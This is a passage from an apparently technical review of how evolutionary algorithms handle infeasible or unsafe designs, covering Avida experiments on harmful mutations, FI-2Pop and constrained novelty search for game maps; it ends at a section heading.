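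Both studies give the percolation argument modest support, since allowing more options at each position opened routes that had looked closed. But the intermediates they count as blocked were only worse than their predecessors, rather than forbidden. The maps are also small. One covers five mutations and the other four positions, in much longer proteins.

### Banning harmful mutations in Avida

The most direct test of a ban on using certain designs as parents comes from Avida, a virtual world in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) compared populations that could have harmful mutations with populations that could not. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010), an earlier version of the work, describes the method in detail.

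Each program had 50 instructions, and one offspring in four carried a single changed instruction. Programs received extra running time for performing logic functions. The hardest of these, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal. Each population started from one ancestor, could grow to 10,000 programs and evolved for about 45,000 generations. Covert ran 50 populations under each set of rules.

To enforce the ban, Covert ran every mutant on a separate test processor before it joined the population. If a mutant was less fit than its parent, the software either restored the parent's code or tried other mutations until it found a permitted one. The ban therefore kept less fit mutants from breeding but still allowed them to be run, whereas a ban on unsafe designs has to prevent them from being run at all. Covert could identify which mutations to exclude only because running them on the test processor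 did no damage.

He tried five versions of the ban. Some also excluded fatal mutations, and some tolerated losses of less than 1%. In all five, the median population ended up significantly less fit than in the unrestricted control. But at least one population under each version became as fit as the best in the control. High fitness was therefore reachable without harmful steps, but most populations didn't reach it in the time available.

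Neutral mutations, which leave fitness unchanged, seem to supply some of those routes. When Covert banned both neutral and harmful mutations, fitness fell much further than when he banned neutral ones alone. When he banned only neutral ones, populations made more use of harmful ones. Across 50 lines of descent, 424 initially harmful mutations later became beneficial in combination with others, compared with 106 in the control. Neutral and harmful mutations can partly replace each other, so banning one kind reduces fitness less if the other is available.

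#### Replaying the evolution of EQU

Covert then traced the ancestry of one program that had evolved EQU. A mutation had cut its ancestor's fitness by 9%, undoing an earlier improvement in copying speed. A neutral mutation followed, and then a third mutation produced EQU and raised fitness to eight times its level before the loss. Without the harmful mutation, the third one would have cut fitness by 99%. He restarted evolution from just before and just after the harmful mutation, with 20 populations from each point.

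| Starting program | New harmful mutations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| With the harmful mutation | Banned | 20 of 20 |
| Its parent | Banned | 0 of 20 |
| Its parent | Allowed | 13 of 20 |

This is clear evidence that the ban prevented the discovery, at least from that starting point and within the length of the replay. All 13 successes in the last row also went through a harmful mutation, though not always the same one. Nine repeated the original route, three took a route with a smaller loss of fitness but one more essential mutation, and one took an even longer route. With so few runs, this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which the number of steps matters a great deal.

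The case was not typical, however. Covert found 36 mutations that began as harmful, became beneficial in combination and survived to the end of the control runs. He replayed each of them with and without the harmful step. In 11 cases, the populations that started with the harmful mutation became significantly fitter, by at least tenfold in six of them. The other 25 cases showed no significant difference. In one of those 25, reversing the order of the two mutations gave a neutral step followed by a beneficial one, and all 20 populations evolved EQU from either starting point.

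In a blog post about the 2013 paper, Covert describes the 11 mutations as necessary for continued evolution. The replays show a little less than that: populations did worse without them over a limited period. But he is surely right that a few rare events made a large difference. There were only 36 candidates in 50 populations. He also says it is impossible to predict which harmful mutation will turn out to help. If so, a rule can't exempt the useful ones in advance.

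Harmful steps may be more common in other systems than in Avida, where about 8% of mutations on the lines of descent in the control runs began as harmful. *From Bad to Good* (2006), a study of simulated RNA molecules, found that nearly a third of the mutations in the surviving lineage were harmful when they arose, and that more than half of these later became neutral or beneficial. These figures don't show how many of the harmful mutations were needed to reach a better design.

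#### How far the result applies to safety constraints

Two features of the experiment make its ban harsher than many safety constraints would be. The first is that Covert allowed only one mutation per offspring, partly so that no program could jump across a valley with two at once. In the bit-string example, this would remove the 26,800-offspring route. The second is the mutation rate. Raising or lowering it substantially reduced or eliminated the benefit of harmful mutations, while sexual recombination did not, according to *Data from: Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013), the public dataset for the later paper.

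The other feature is that Covert's rule compares each program with its parent. It can reject a program whose parent is fitter and accept the same program when the parent is weaker. In the picture of points and lines, the rule keeps every point but lets a population move only up or sideways along the lines. A safety constraint deletes the same points whatever direction the search comes from, and still lets it go downhill through safe designs. The experiment shows that a search can need steps that lower fitness. It doesn't show how often those steps fall in a forbidden class, which would require a fixed list of forbidden programs.

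### When lethal designs speed evolution up

Covert also tried banning only fatal mutations, which leave a program unable to copy itself. This made no significant difference to final fitness, because a program with no offspring can't be a stepping stone.

Blavatska and Waclaw (2023), in *Evolutionary adaptation is facilitated by the presence of lethal genotypes*, describe a model in which adding fatal mutations makes evolution faster. Each organism in the model is a string of up to eight bits. The starting string reproduces at a rate of 0.5, the target string at the highest rate, 1, and every other string at a random rate. Organisms die at a rate $N/K$, where $N$ is the current population and $K$ is 1,000, so crowding makes death more likely. Each birth produces a viable mutant with probability $\mu = 0.04$ and a dead one with probability $\gamma$.

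With eight-bit strings, the population reached the target about a thousand times faster when $\gamma$ was raised from 0 to 0.75. This happened even though the higher value makes about 19 mutations in 20 fatal and shrinks the population to around a fifth of capacity, so it produces fewer viable mutants.

The explanation lies in how long poorly adapted organisms survive. Suppose the commonest type reproduces at rate $f_0$, and the population must pass through a valley of types that reproduce at a lower rate $f_i$. Crowding adjusts until deaths balance the successful copying of the commonest type. A type in the valley then declines at the rate

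$$(f_0 - f_i)(1 - \gamma - \mu)$$

Fatal mutations reduce every type's successful copying by the same proportion, which shrinks the gap between fitter and less fit types. If $f_0$ is 1 and $f_i$ is 0.7, a line of organisms in the valley declines at a rate of 0.288 without fatal mutations and 0.063 with them. The line therefore lasts about 4.6 times as long with them, so it has more time to produce the next mutation needed to cross.

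This gain applies at each type in the valley, while the smaller population slows the crossing only once. By Blavatska and Waclaw's formula, the two effects cancel if the valley is one type wide, but the crossing is about 4.6 times faster if it is two wide and about 21 times faster if it is three wide. Their simulations of a simple valley agree well with the formula. Fatal mutations slowed evolution on the shortest strings and on a flat landscape, where there is no valley to cross.

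Whether this finding supports the death penalty, the rule that infeasible designs leave no offspring, depends on where the lethal types lie. In this model they are outside the map, attached equally to every string, and none lies between the start and the target. The stepping stones are the poorly adapted types, all of which can breed. Like Covert's experiments, the model shows that evolution can gain from tolerating weak intermediates. It also shows that deaths elsewhere can make a population more tolerant of them.

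The speed-up also depends on the link between crowding and death. Many genetic algorithms refill a fixed number of places in each generation, so a loss that removes the same fraction of every type should cancel out, leaving selection against weak designs as strong as before. The model also includes no penalty for a death, which would be a poor assumption for a search in which each fatal trial destroys a robot.

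### Theorems on keeping infeasible designs

Computer scientists have studied the same question mathematically. They ask how many designs an evolutionary algorithm evaluates, on average, before it finds the best one, and how this number grows with the size of the design, $n$. Problems count as easy if the number grows like a power of $n$, and as hard if it grows exponentially.

Yu and Zhou (2008), in *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, derived a sufficient condition and a separate necessary condition for infeasible designs to help. They also proved that using infeasible designs can turn a hard problem into an easy one. In the bit-string example, with $k$ forbidden designs in a row and a flip probability of $1/n$, jumping over them takes roughly $e\,n^{k+1}$ offspring, while crossing them one at a time takes roughly $e\,(k+1)\,n$. If the forbidden stretch gets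 longer as the designs get bigger, only the number of offspring needed for the jump grows exponentially.

Keeping infeasible designs can also backfire. Many algorithms lower the score of an infeasible design by a penalty proportional to how badly it breaks the constraint. Zhou and He, in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems*, showed that some problems become much easier with heavier penalties and others with lighter ones. For the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the average running time could be polynomial or exponential depending on the size of the penalty. A search with a light penalty may spend its time on valuable but overweight packings, while one with a heavy penalty may never cross the overweight region to reach a better packing.

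*Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) re-examines an earlier analysis of two simple test problems, which had argued that infeasible designs help or hinder depending on the landscape. It concludes that the important effect of infeasible designs is on the chance of finding the best design at all, not on how the running time grows. An algorithm can be quick whenever it succeeds and still get stuck in most of its runs. For a search meant to make discoveries, getting stuck is a more serious failure than being slow.

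While and Hingston also found that treating the constraint as a second objective worked better than the earlier single-objective methods. The algorithm then tries to raise the score and reduce the violation at the same time, and can keep designs that do well on either one. But He, Wang and Zhou (2015), in *Analysis of Solution Quality of a Multiobjective Optimization-based Evolutionary Algorithm*, constructed knapsack problems on which such an algorithm can take exponential time even though it keeps overweight packings.

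With 100 items, one of their problems has a weight limit of 100. One large item weighs 100 and is worth 100, so the best choice is to pack it alone. Fifty medium items weigh 4 each and are worth 1 each, and the remaining 49 items weigh almost nothing and are worth very little. Packing 25 medium items also fills the knapsack exactly, but they are worth only 25 in total.

In the worst case, the algorithm starts with only these 25-item packings and versions of them that are overweight by one tiny item. To reach the best packing, it must remove all 25 medium items and add the large one. Removing only a few medium items first lowers the value, and adding the large item first makes the knapsack far overweight, so the algorithm discards both results. A single mutation must therefore remove all 25 medium items, which happens at most about once in $10^{50}$ offspring when each bit flips with probability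 1/100.

Starting from a better solution avoids this trap. When He and colleagues began with a greedy method, which packs the most valuable items first and then tries again with those that offer the most value for their weight, the algorithm was guaranteed at least half the best possible value from the outset. But they constructed another problem on which doing even slightly better than half could still take exponential time.

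These are worst cases on problems built to be difficult, so they don't show how often such traps occur in practice. They do show that keeping some infeasible designs isn't enough. In the knapsack example, the algorithm keeps packings that barely exceed the weight limit but discards a packing with the large item and 24 medium ones, which weighs 196 and is a step on the way out of the trap. Any method that favours infeasible designs for being close to feasible risks the same mistake when the useful stepping stones break the rule badly.

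## How can an unsafe design be a parent without ever being run?

A design that never runs has no performance score, and an evolutionary algorithm normally needs one to choose parents. But the algorithm needs only a design's description to copy and alter it, so an unsafe design can still be a parent if the algorithm chooses it on some other basis. The feasible-infeasible two-population genetic algorithm (FI-2Pop) bases this choice on how badly the design breaks the rules.

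### Death penalty, penalty functions and repair

*On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues, 2008) presents the method as a response to the weaknesses of older ones. The simplest older method, the death penalty, discards every infeasible design. It makes no use of an infeasible design's performance, but it also loses parts that might be valuable in another design. When feasible designs are rare, it leaves the search without direction. *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (Özer and Wolfert, 2026) points out that a random starting population may contain no feasible designs. If they all get the same lowest score, the scores don't distinguish the nearly feasible designs from the rest, and the search may stall.

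A penalty function lets infeasible designs compete but marks them down. If $Z(x)$ is the performance of design $x$ and $v(x)$ is the amount by which it violates the constraints, a typical score is

$$W(x) = Z(x) - \lambda\, v(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. Suppose a feasible design scores 10, and an infeasible one would score 14 but has a violation of 3. With $\lambda = 1$ the infeasible design wins by 11 to 10, and with $\lambda = 2$ it loses by 8 to 10. As with the knapsack problem in the previous section, a penalty can be too light or too heavy, and Kimbrough and colleagues say that nobody has found a principled way to set it.

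Unsafe designs pose a more basic problem, because the formula includes $Z(x)$ and somebody has to run the design to find it. Kononova, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of being constrained*, note that in most real applications nobody can evaluate an infeasible design, because it describes something physically impossible or leads to an undefined calculation. Methods that use the performance of infeasible designs therefore apply to fewer problems. They also have extra information, so comparing them with methods that don't use it may be unfair.

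Repair turns each infeasible design into a feasible one before the search continues. Somebody has to write a repair procedure for each kind of problem, and that procedure can end up doing most of the searching. Kononova and colleagues cite work on differential evolution, a widely used method for numerical problems, in which some of the best versions generated up to 93% infeasible designs on difficult tests. They ask whether the algorithm or the repair procedure is steering the search when so many designs need repair.

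### How the two populations work

FI-2Pop repeats the following steps.

1. Test every design for feasibility, and put the feasible and infeasible ones in separate populations.
2. Choose parents in the feasible population by performance alone.
3. Choose parents in the infeasible population by constraint violation alone, favouring designs that violate the constraints less.
4. Breed within each population, never between them.
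5. Test the offspring and move each one to the population where it belongs. If a population has grown too large, remove some of its members, mostly those that do worst by that population's own standard.

The two populations mix only when a parent in one produces offspring that belong in the other. The algorithm never needs the performance of an infeasible design, so nobody has to run one.

In the earlier example, A is a permitted design, B is a forbidden one and C is a discovery. If A produces B as an offspring, B goes into the infeasible population. If B's violation is small enough for it to compete there, it can have offspring of its own. If one of these is C, it passes the test, moves to the feasible population and is run. The search has then taken the short two-step route from A to C without running B.

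The search can also start with no feasible designs. Kimbrough and colleagues mention an application to a financial product in which the first feasible design appeared only after more than 2,500 generations. A strict death penalty would have left that search with no parents to breed from.

The drawback is that selection among infeasible designs ignores quality, so a design one change away from a breakthrough has no advantage over a worthless one with the same violation. Kimbrough and colleagues see some benefit in this, because parents chosen without regard to performance tend to have offspring unlike the designs already in the feasible population.

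Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, found a way to take quality into account when choosing infeasible parents without measuring the parents' own performance. Their program scores the performance of feasible designs only. Whenever an infeasible design has a feasible offspring, the program records the offspring's score. A neural network learns from these records to predict how good an infeasible design's feasible offspring will be, weighted by the chance of getting a feasible one. The infeasible designs with the best predictions are then the most likely to breed.

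Gallotta and colleagues tested the new method on spaceships for a video game, where blocks must not overlap and every ship needs certain parts. Over 20 runs, the best ship scored 2.97 on average with the best version of the method and 2.89 with standard FI-2Pop, a gain of about 3%. The network needs many examples, so they expect the method to work best where infeasible parents often have feasible offspring. That may not happen often under a strict safety rule.

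### What one traced run shows

Kimbrough and colleagues followed a single run of FI-2Pop in detail. The problem, known as Yuan, is to minimize an objective over three continuous and four yes-or-no variables, subject to nine constraints. The best published value is 4.5796. Each population had 50 members, and the run lasted 5,000 generations. By generation 136, the best feasible design's value was about 0.5% from the published one, and by the end the two matched to four decimal places.

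In each generation, infeasible parents produced about three feasible offspring, and feasible parents produced five to seven infeasible ones. In many generations, none of the feasible offspring of infeasible parents survived their first round of selection in the feasible population. Those that did survive were noticeably different from the designs already there.

The clearest sign of a stepping stone is in the four yes-or-no variables, which are 1, 1, 0, 1 in the best solution. This pattern first appeared in the feasible population in generation 20, then disappeared from it. It appeared in the infeasible population in generation 26 and was present there in most later generations. Kimbrough and colleagues take this as evidence that the infeasible population preserves useful material that a single population might lose.

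One run can show that such exchanges happen, but not that the discovery depended on them. Four yes-or-no variables have only 16 possible patterns, so mutation might well have restored the winning one anyway. A stronger test would restart the run from generation 26 with and without infeasible parents, as Covert did with harmful mutations in Avida. Kimbrough and colleagues say the run is typical and the algorithm solves this problem reliably, but they don't report results for a version that bars infeasible parents.

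The run also showed how much one constraint was limiting the results, which nobody would know if the infeasible designs were too dangerous to test. In generation 236, an infeasible design reached a value of 4.47, better than any feasible design can achieve, by breaking a single constraint (4.87 against a limit of 4.64). Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could use such cases to judge whether relaxing a limit is worthwhile. They knew about this one because they had computed the objective for infeasible designs to study the run, although the algorithm never used those values.

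### Where the best designs have to lie

Selection pushes the infeasible population towards the boundary. In the traced run, the average violation fell from 0.28 in the first hundred generations to 0.013 in the last hundred. Designs just outside the boundary tend to have offspring just inside it, so Kimbrough and colleagues expect the method to help most when the best feasible designs are near the boundary.

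Safety constraints often create this situation. In the double pendulum described earlier, for example, the best permitted swing stops just short of the unsafe zone.

If the best design lies well inside the feasible region, Kimbrough and colleagues expect the second population to contribute little, and the search may be slower. The worst case is a problem with fairly good designs near the boundary and the best design far from it. FI-2Pop might converge on the designs near the boundary, and Kimbrough and colleagues suggest a death penalty may do better on such problems.

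According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Kimbrough and colleagues prove that this result doesn't apply when the constraints are fixed. FI-2Pop could therefore outperform other methods on average, but Kimbrough and colleagues say it is unknown whether it beats even random search on average for a given set of constraints.

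### Comparisons with other methods

Kimbrough and colleagues cite several earlier tests of their own in which FI-2Pop did better than standard ways of handling constraints. Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable.

*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a death penalty on a search for formulas that had to fit data and also have the right shape. For example, a formula for the friction between two plates should never predict more friction at higher pressure. The study ran each method 30 times on each of 42 test problems.

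The death penalty did not differ significantly from FI-2Pop in accuracy, either with or without an extra step that fine-tuned the numbers in each formula. The difference was closest to significant for the fine-tuned version, where FI-2Pop had the lower error on more problems, but the p-value was 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The methods also used different ways of writing formulas, so this is not a clean test. It may be fairer to compare each method with its own unconstrained version. Adding the constraints made the results worse on 27 of the 42 problems under the plain death penalty, 32 under the fine-tuned one and only 19 under FI-2Pop. That is mild evidence that a death penalty harms results more than FI-2Pop does, though one way of writing formulas may work better with constraints than the other.

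Haider, de Franca and colleagues continued this work in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021). They tested two algorithms, NSGA-II and MOEA/D, that keep infeasible formulas in a single population and try to reduce both the prediction error and each constraint violation. On 13 problems with noise-free data, NSGA-II had a lower error than the death penalty on 10 and tied on three. MOEA/D was better than the death penalty on five, worse on five and tied on three, so keeping infeasible formulas is not enough to explain NSGA-II's success. Both algorithms also compute the prediction error of infeasible formulas, which is harmless for a formula but would mean running an unsafe robot.

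*A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (Yiu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains the comparison least favourable to FI-2Pop. The task was to generate game maps in which neighbouring tiles fitted together and the longest of the shortest routes between any two points on the map's paths was an exact length. The paper compares FI-2Pop with a penalty function and with a method that builds the tile rules into map generation. This last method fills in one square at a time and, after each choice, rules out any tiles that no longer fit in the remaining squares. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded, with a range where the paper tests two versions of the built-in rules.

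| Required path length | FI-2Pop | Penalty function | Built-in rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| 40 | 84% | 95% | 98–100% |
| 50 | 49% | 65% | 95–97% |
| 60 | 8% | 16% | 72–84% |

When the map also had to contain a long river, FI-2Pop succeeded in at most 4% of runs at any length, compared with 14% for the penalty function and 59% for built-in rules. Yiu and colleagues warn that their population of 48 may have been too small for FI-2Pop, which has to divide it in two.

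Built-in rules did best even though the search never bred from a map with mismatched tiles. This is consistent with the argument for stepping stones, because building in the rules also changes which maps are one step apart. Changing one early choice can change many later tiles, so the search can move in one step between two legal maps that would otherwise be separated by many illegal ones. Where somebody can find such an encoding, infeasible parents may be unnecessary. The limits on the walking robot's joints are a simple safety rule of this kind, but few safety rules are as easy to build in.

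### Two conditions for using it as a safety measure

None of these experiments involved danger. FI-2Pop could serve as a safety measure only if someone can determine, without running a design, whether it violates the constraint and by how much.

The problems above meet the first condition easily. In Yuan, the program puts seven numbers into some inequalities, and for the spaceships it checks whether blocks overlap. Formulas are harder to check because they have to behave properly over a whole range of inputs, and nobody can try them all. Kronberger and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If $x$ lies between 1 and 3 and $y$ between 2 and 5, then $x + y$ must lie between 3 and 8. The same method bounds how steeply a formula can rise or fall anywhere in the range.

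These limits can be too wide. For the expression $x - x$, which is always zero, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2 because it treats the two $x$'s as unrelated. The check therefore never passes a formula that breaks the rule, but it does reject some that obey it. For safety, a wrong rejection is better than a wrong pass, and FI-2Pop reduces the harm because a good design that fails the check can still be a parent, whereas under a death penalty it is lost. Checking a rule that a robot must not fall over, however, usually takes a trial, or at least a model learned from trials.

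The second condition gives the infeasible population a direction. Özer and Wolfert, whose example is a steel support frame with a fixed safety requirement, propose this measure of violation:

$$v(x) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \max\left(0, \frac{h_j(x)}{s_j}\right)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the amount by which design $x$ exceeds limit $j$, $s_j$ is a scale that makes different units comparable, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. Suppose a frame exceeds a load limit by 12 tonnes, with a scale of 100 tonnes, and a bending limit by 3 millimetres, with a scale of 10 millimetres. With equal weights, its violation is $0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Correcting the bending alone would reduce this to 0.06, so the search can rank the corrected frame above the original even though both are unsafe.

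Özer and Wolfert then rank infeasible designs by a weighted mix of low constraint violation and good performance, which again requires knowing how an unsafe design performs. Their formula allows all the weight to go on violation, in which case the ranking would use the same information as FI-2Pop's. They don't report a test of how much the graded score helps.

Some safety measures can't rank unsafe designs against each other. The standard version of FI-2Pop that Gallotta and colleagues describe counts how many constraints a design breaks, so with a single safety rule every unsafe design scores one. The walking robot's safety margin has a similar flaw because it is the distance to the nearest unsafe position, which is zero for every position that is already unsafe. A gait predicted to end a centimetre outside the circle gets the same value as one predicted to end a metre outside. To guide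 the search from infeasible parents, the robot's program would have to measure the distance back to the nearest safe position. Even a measure that ranks unsafe designs can lead the search in the wrong direction, as in the knapsack trap in the previous section.

The feasibility check also has to be most reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe designs, where FI-2Pop does most of its searching. The algorithm runs any offspring that passes the check, and as both populations approach the boundary, more of their offspring are borderline. A check that can err in either direction, as a learned model can, is most likely to let an unsafe design through there. A safety buffer would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude some of the designs near the boundary that the second population is meant to find.

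## Does keeping unsafe parents widen what novelty search finds?

FI-2Pop looks for a single best design, whereas open-ended search looks for many different ones. Infeasible parents might be more useful in open-ended search, because their offspring tend to differ from the designs the search already has. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015) tested this in *Constrained Novelty Search* by adding an infeasible population to novelty search and generating maps for strategy games. Keeping unplayable maps as parents made the playable ones much more varied when the search combined old maps to create new ones, but most of the benefit disappeared when it used mutation alone.

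### Maps that a program can check without playing them

Each map is a square grid of tiles. A tile can be open ground, an obstacle, a player's base or a resource for players to collect. A playable map has an open path from every base to every other base and to every resource. A program can check this by tracing paths across the grid.

Bigger maps break the rule far more often. Out of a million random maps of each size, about 30,000 were playable with 64 tiles, 852 with 144 tiles and only 10 with 256 tiles. (Another rule limits the number of bases and resources, but a repair procedure enforces it by adding or removing them at random.)

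For maps that break the path rule, Liapis and colleagues define the distance from feasibility as

$$f_{\mathrm{inf}} = \frac{u_b}{B(B-1)} + \frac{u_r}{RB}$$

where $B$ is the number of bases, $R$ the number of resources, $u_b$ the number of pairs of bases with no path between them, and $u_r$ the number of base-to-resource pairs with no path. Suppose a map has two bases with a path between them and four resources, which makes eight base-to-resource pairs. If obstacles surround one resource, neither base can reach it, so two of the eight paths are blocked. The distance is $0 + 2/8 = 0.25$.

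The formula counts broken connections, not the work needed to mend them. If a wall cuts off one of the two bases from everything else, the distance is $1/2 + 4/8 = 1$, counting the pair of bases once. Yet removing a single obstacle might fix either map. The weights are also a matter of choice. An earlier paper, *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013), gives blocked resources half the weight, so the first map would score 0.125.

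### Four versions of novelty search

A penalty function doesn't carry over easily to novelty search. A novelty score compares a design with its neighbours, and it is unclear whether a penalty should lower only the infeasible design's own score or also change its distance from feasible neighbours. Separate populations avoid the problem, because the algorithm never compares a feasible design with an infeasible one. Liapis and colleagues compared four methods:

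- Unconstrained novelty search ignores playability.
- Minimal criteria novelty search (MCNS) gives every unplayable map a score of zero, which is a form of death penalty.
- Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) breeds playable maps for novelty and, in a separate population, breeds unplayable maps towards feasibility.
- Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) also has two populations, but breeds both for novelty.

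In all four, the distance between two maps is the share of tiles that differ, and the novelty score uses the 20 nearest neighbours. FI2NS keeps a separate archive for each population, so an unplayable map counts as novel if it differs from other unplayable maps.

FINS and FI2NS also use an offspring boost. In the original FI-2Pop, each population produces as many offspring as it has members, so if two maps out of 100 are playable, they produce two offspring between them. With the boost, playable maps produce half of all offspring whenever they are in the minority, so those two maps would produce 50.

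In their main experiments, Liapis and colleagues kept 100 maps in total, ran the search for 100 generations and repeated each set-up 50 times. They tried two ways of making new maps. With recombination, two parents exchange a section of their maps, and the offspring has a 1% chance of mutation. With mutation alone, the offspring is a copy of one parent with 5% to 20% of its tiles altered. Each altered tile either swaps places with a neighbour or changes from open ground to an obstacle or vice versa.

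### Finding the first playable map

On large maps, the random starting population almost never contained a playable map. The table shows how many of the 50 runs found one and the average generation in which they did.

| Method | Runs, recombination | Generation | Runs, mutation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 34 | 53.7 | 50 | 16.9 |
| MCNS | 7 | 43.3 | 50 | 20.4 |
| FINS | 50 | 8.5 | 50 | 6.2 |
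| FI2NS | 30 | 60.5 | 50 | 17.1 |

Until MCNS finds a playable map, every map scores zero and the algorithm picks parents at random. FINS scores unplayable maps by how close they come to satisfying the rule, so it found a playable one in every run. Unconstrained novelty search often found a playable map but soon lost it, since nothing in its score favoured keeping it. At the end of a run, it had 0.1 playable large maps on average.

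The first test of FINS, reported in *Sentient Sketchbook* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013), had an even starker result. Large maps had to connect eight bases and at least 12 resources. MCNS found no playable map in 20 runs, while FINS found one in every run, after about 11 generations on average. Ordinary FI-2Pop, which breeds its playable maps for quality, also succeeded in all 20 runs and took about as long. The early success therefore came from breeding unplayable maps towards feasibility, not from searching for novelty among playable ones.

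*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a different remedy, which is to start with a loose criterion and tighten it as the search goes on. This avoids the random phase, but applying a safety rule this way would mean running unsafe designs until the rule was strict enough to exclude them.

In safety problems, finding a first safe design is often the smaller difficulty. Someone developing a robot controller usually has a safe one already, even if it only makes the robot stand still. The more important question is whether unsafe parents still help once the search has a safe design to build on.

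### Starting from one known playable map

Lehman and Stanley had suggested giving MCNS a known feasible design to start from. Liapis and colleagues did this for all four methods, adding one handmade playable map to an otherwise random population. They measured diversity as the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps in the final population. These are the results for large maps, again over 50 runs.

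| Method | Diversity, recombination | Playable maps | Diversity, mutation | Playable maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNS | 0.274 | 95.5 | 0.490 | 26.6 |
| FINS | 0.360 | 49.4 | 0.472 | 14.4 |
| FI2NS | 0.431 | 45.4 | 0.467 | 13.1 |

When every method started with a known playable map and used recombination, two playable maps from MCNS differed in about 70 of their 256 tiles on average, compared with 92 for FINS and 110 for FI2NS. This is the strongest evidence in the study that infeasible parents widen a search, because no method could gain an advantage by finding its first playable map sooner. In the runs that started from random maps, some of the diversity of FINS came from finding a playable map early, which left it more generations to explore. Starting with a known map raised the diversity of MCNS from 0.176 to 0.274 and that of FI2NS from 0.293 to 0.431, but made no difference to FINS.

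Liapis and colleagues did not trace the maps' ancestry, but the rules of the algorithms suggest why MCNS did badly. At the start, the known map is usually the only one with a score above zero, so MCNS picks it as both parents. Combining a map with itself changes nothing, so new variety can come only from the 1% chance of mutation. FINS and FI2NS also keep about 99 random unplayable maps, which breed with one another. Any playable offspring they produce brings in tiles that the known map never had.

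On this account, the infeasible population mainly supplies variety, which is valuable when the search has no other good source of it. This claim is weaker than the claim that particular unplayable maps are stepping stones to particular discoveries.

With mutation alone, every offspring adds variety, and MCNS moved slightly ahead of both two-population methods, although the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. MCNS with mutation also produced more varied maps than FI2NS with recombination (0.490 against 0.431). So on large maps, switching to mutation increased diversity more than keeping infeasible parents did.

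Step size may be part of the reason. Mutation changes between 13 and 51 tiles of a large map at once, so an offspring can land well beyond a group of unplayable maps that would block a search taking smaller steps, just as flipping several bits at once can jump over a forbidden design. Many of these offspring are unplayable too, which explains why all the methods ended with fewer playable maps. But large steps waste little computation here, because the program can discard an unplayable offspring as soon as it has checked the grid.

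The measure may also favour mutation, because it rewards any change of tiles, however pointless. In their earlier paper, Liapis and colleagues warn that this can push the diversity scores towards a ceiling, where differences between methods would be hard to see. But a ceiling can't fully explain the results from the known large map, where scores of 0.47 to 0.49 still had room to rise. In the same paper, MCNS, FINS and FI2NS all reached about 0.60 with mutation on a population of 500 large maps from a random start.

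### When the extra population pays off

Across all their experiments, Liapis and colleagues compared the methods in 42 cases, covering every combination of three map sizes, two ways of making offspring and seven set-ups. Five of the set-ups used different population sizes from a random start, and the other two started with known playable maps. FINS and FI2NS were each significantly more diverse than MCNS in 28 cases. MCNS had significantly more playable maps than the other methods in all but one case.

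Most of the failures came from small populations. In the 12 cases with 20 or 50 maps, FINS was significantly more diverse than MCNS in one case, and FI2NS was in three. In the other 30 cases, FINS was significantly more diverse than MCNS in 27, and FI2NS was in 25. Splitting a small population in two leaves too few playable maps to explore with. With 20 maps and mutation alone, MCNS was the most diverse method.

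These counts don't measure the size of the gains. For example, on small maps with mutation alone and a random start, FINS scored 0.603 and MCNS scored 0.577, a difference of fewer than two tiles in 64. With recombination, FINS scored 0.467 and MCNS scored 0.402.

Which unplayable maps are worth breeding from depends on where the playable ones lie. FINS draws unplayable maps towards the nearest part of the boundary, which helps when playable maps are rare but may send many of them to the same place. FI2NS spreads unplayable maps out, so they can reach separate regions of playable maps. From a random start with recombination, FI2NS was more diverse on medium maps (0.481 against 0.418), where it found a playable map in every run. FINS was more diverse on large maps (0.361 against 0.293), where FI2NS often found no playable maps. When the search started from a known large map, FI2NS was again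 more diverse than FINS.

FINS can therefore fall into the knapsack trap described earlier, where designs close to feasibility were not useful stepping stones. FI2NS does not favour such designs, but it also has no mechanism to guide it towards the feasible region.

The offspring boost was essential for FI2NS. On large maps with recombination and a random start, FI2NS without the boost finished with an average of 1.2 playable maps and a diversity of 0.036. With the boost, it finished with 44.1 playable maps and a diversity of 0.293. In 12 comparisons covering both methods, the boost always produced more playable maps, and it significantly raised diversity in 10.

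Without the boost, keeping infeasible parents could be worse than discarding them. On large maps with mutation alone, FINS scored 0.410 without the boost and 0.544 with it, while MCNS scored 0.540. The boost gives the infeasible population fewer offspring, so the best results came from letting unplayable maps breed but limiting their share of the offspring.

When applied to safety, the comparison may be unfair to the two-population methods because every method had the same total number of maps, playable or not. If designs are much easier to check than to run, the number of feasible designs is a better measure of the effort a search requires. In the final generation of the runs from one known large map with recombination, MCNS had about 96 playable maps and FI2NS about 45. If only feasible designs were run, FI2NS would therefore have needed roughly half as many trials, and could have used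 a larger population for the same number of trials. Liapis and colleagues did not compare the methods at an equal number of trials.

### Different tiles are not discoveries

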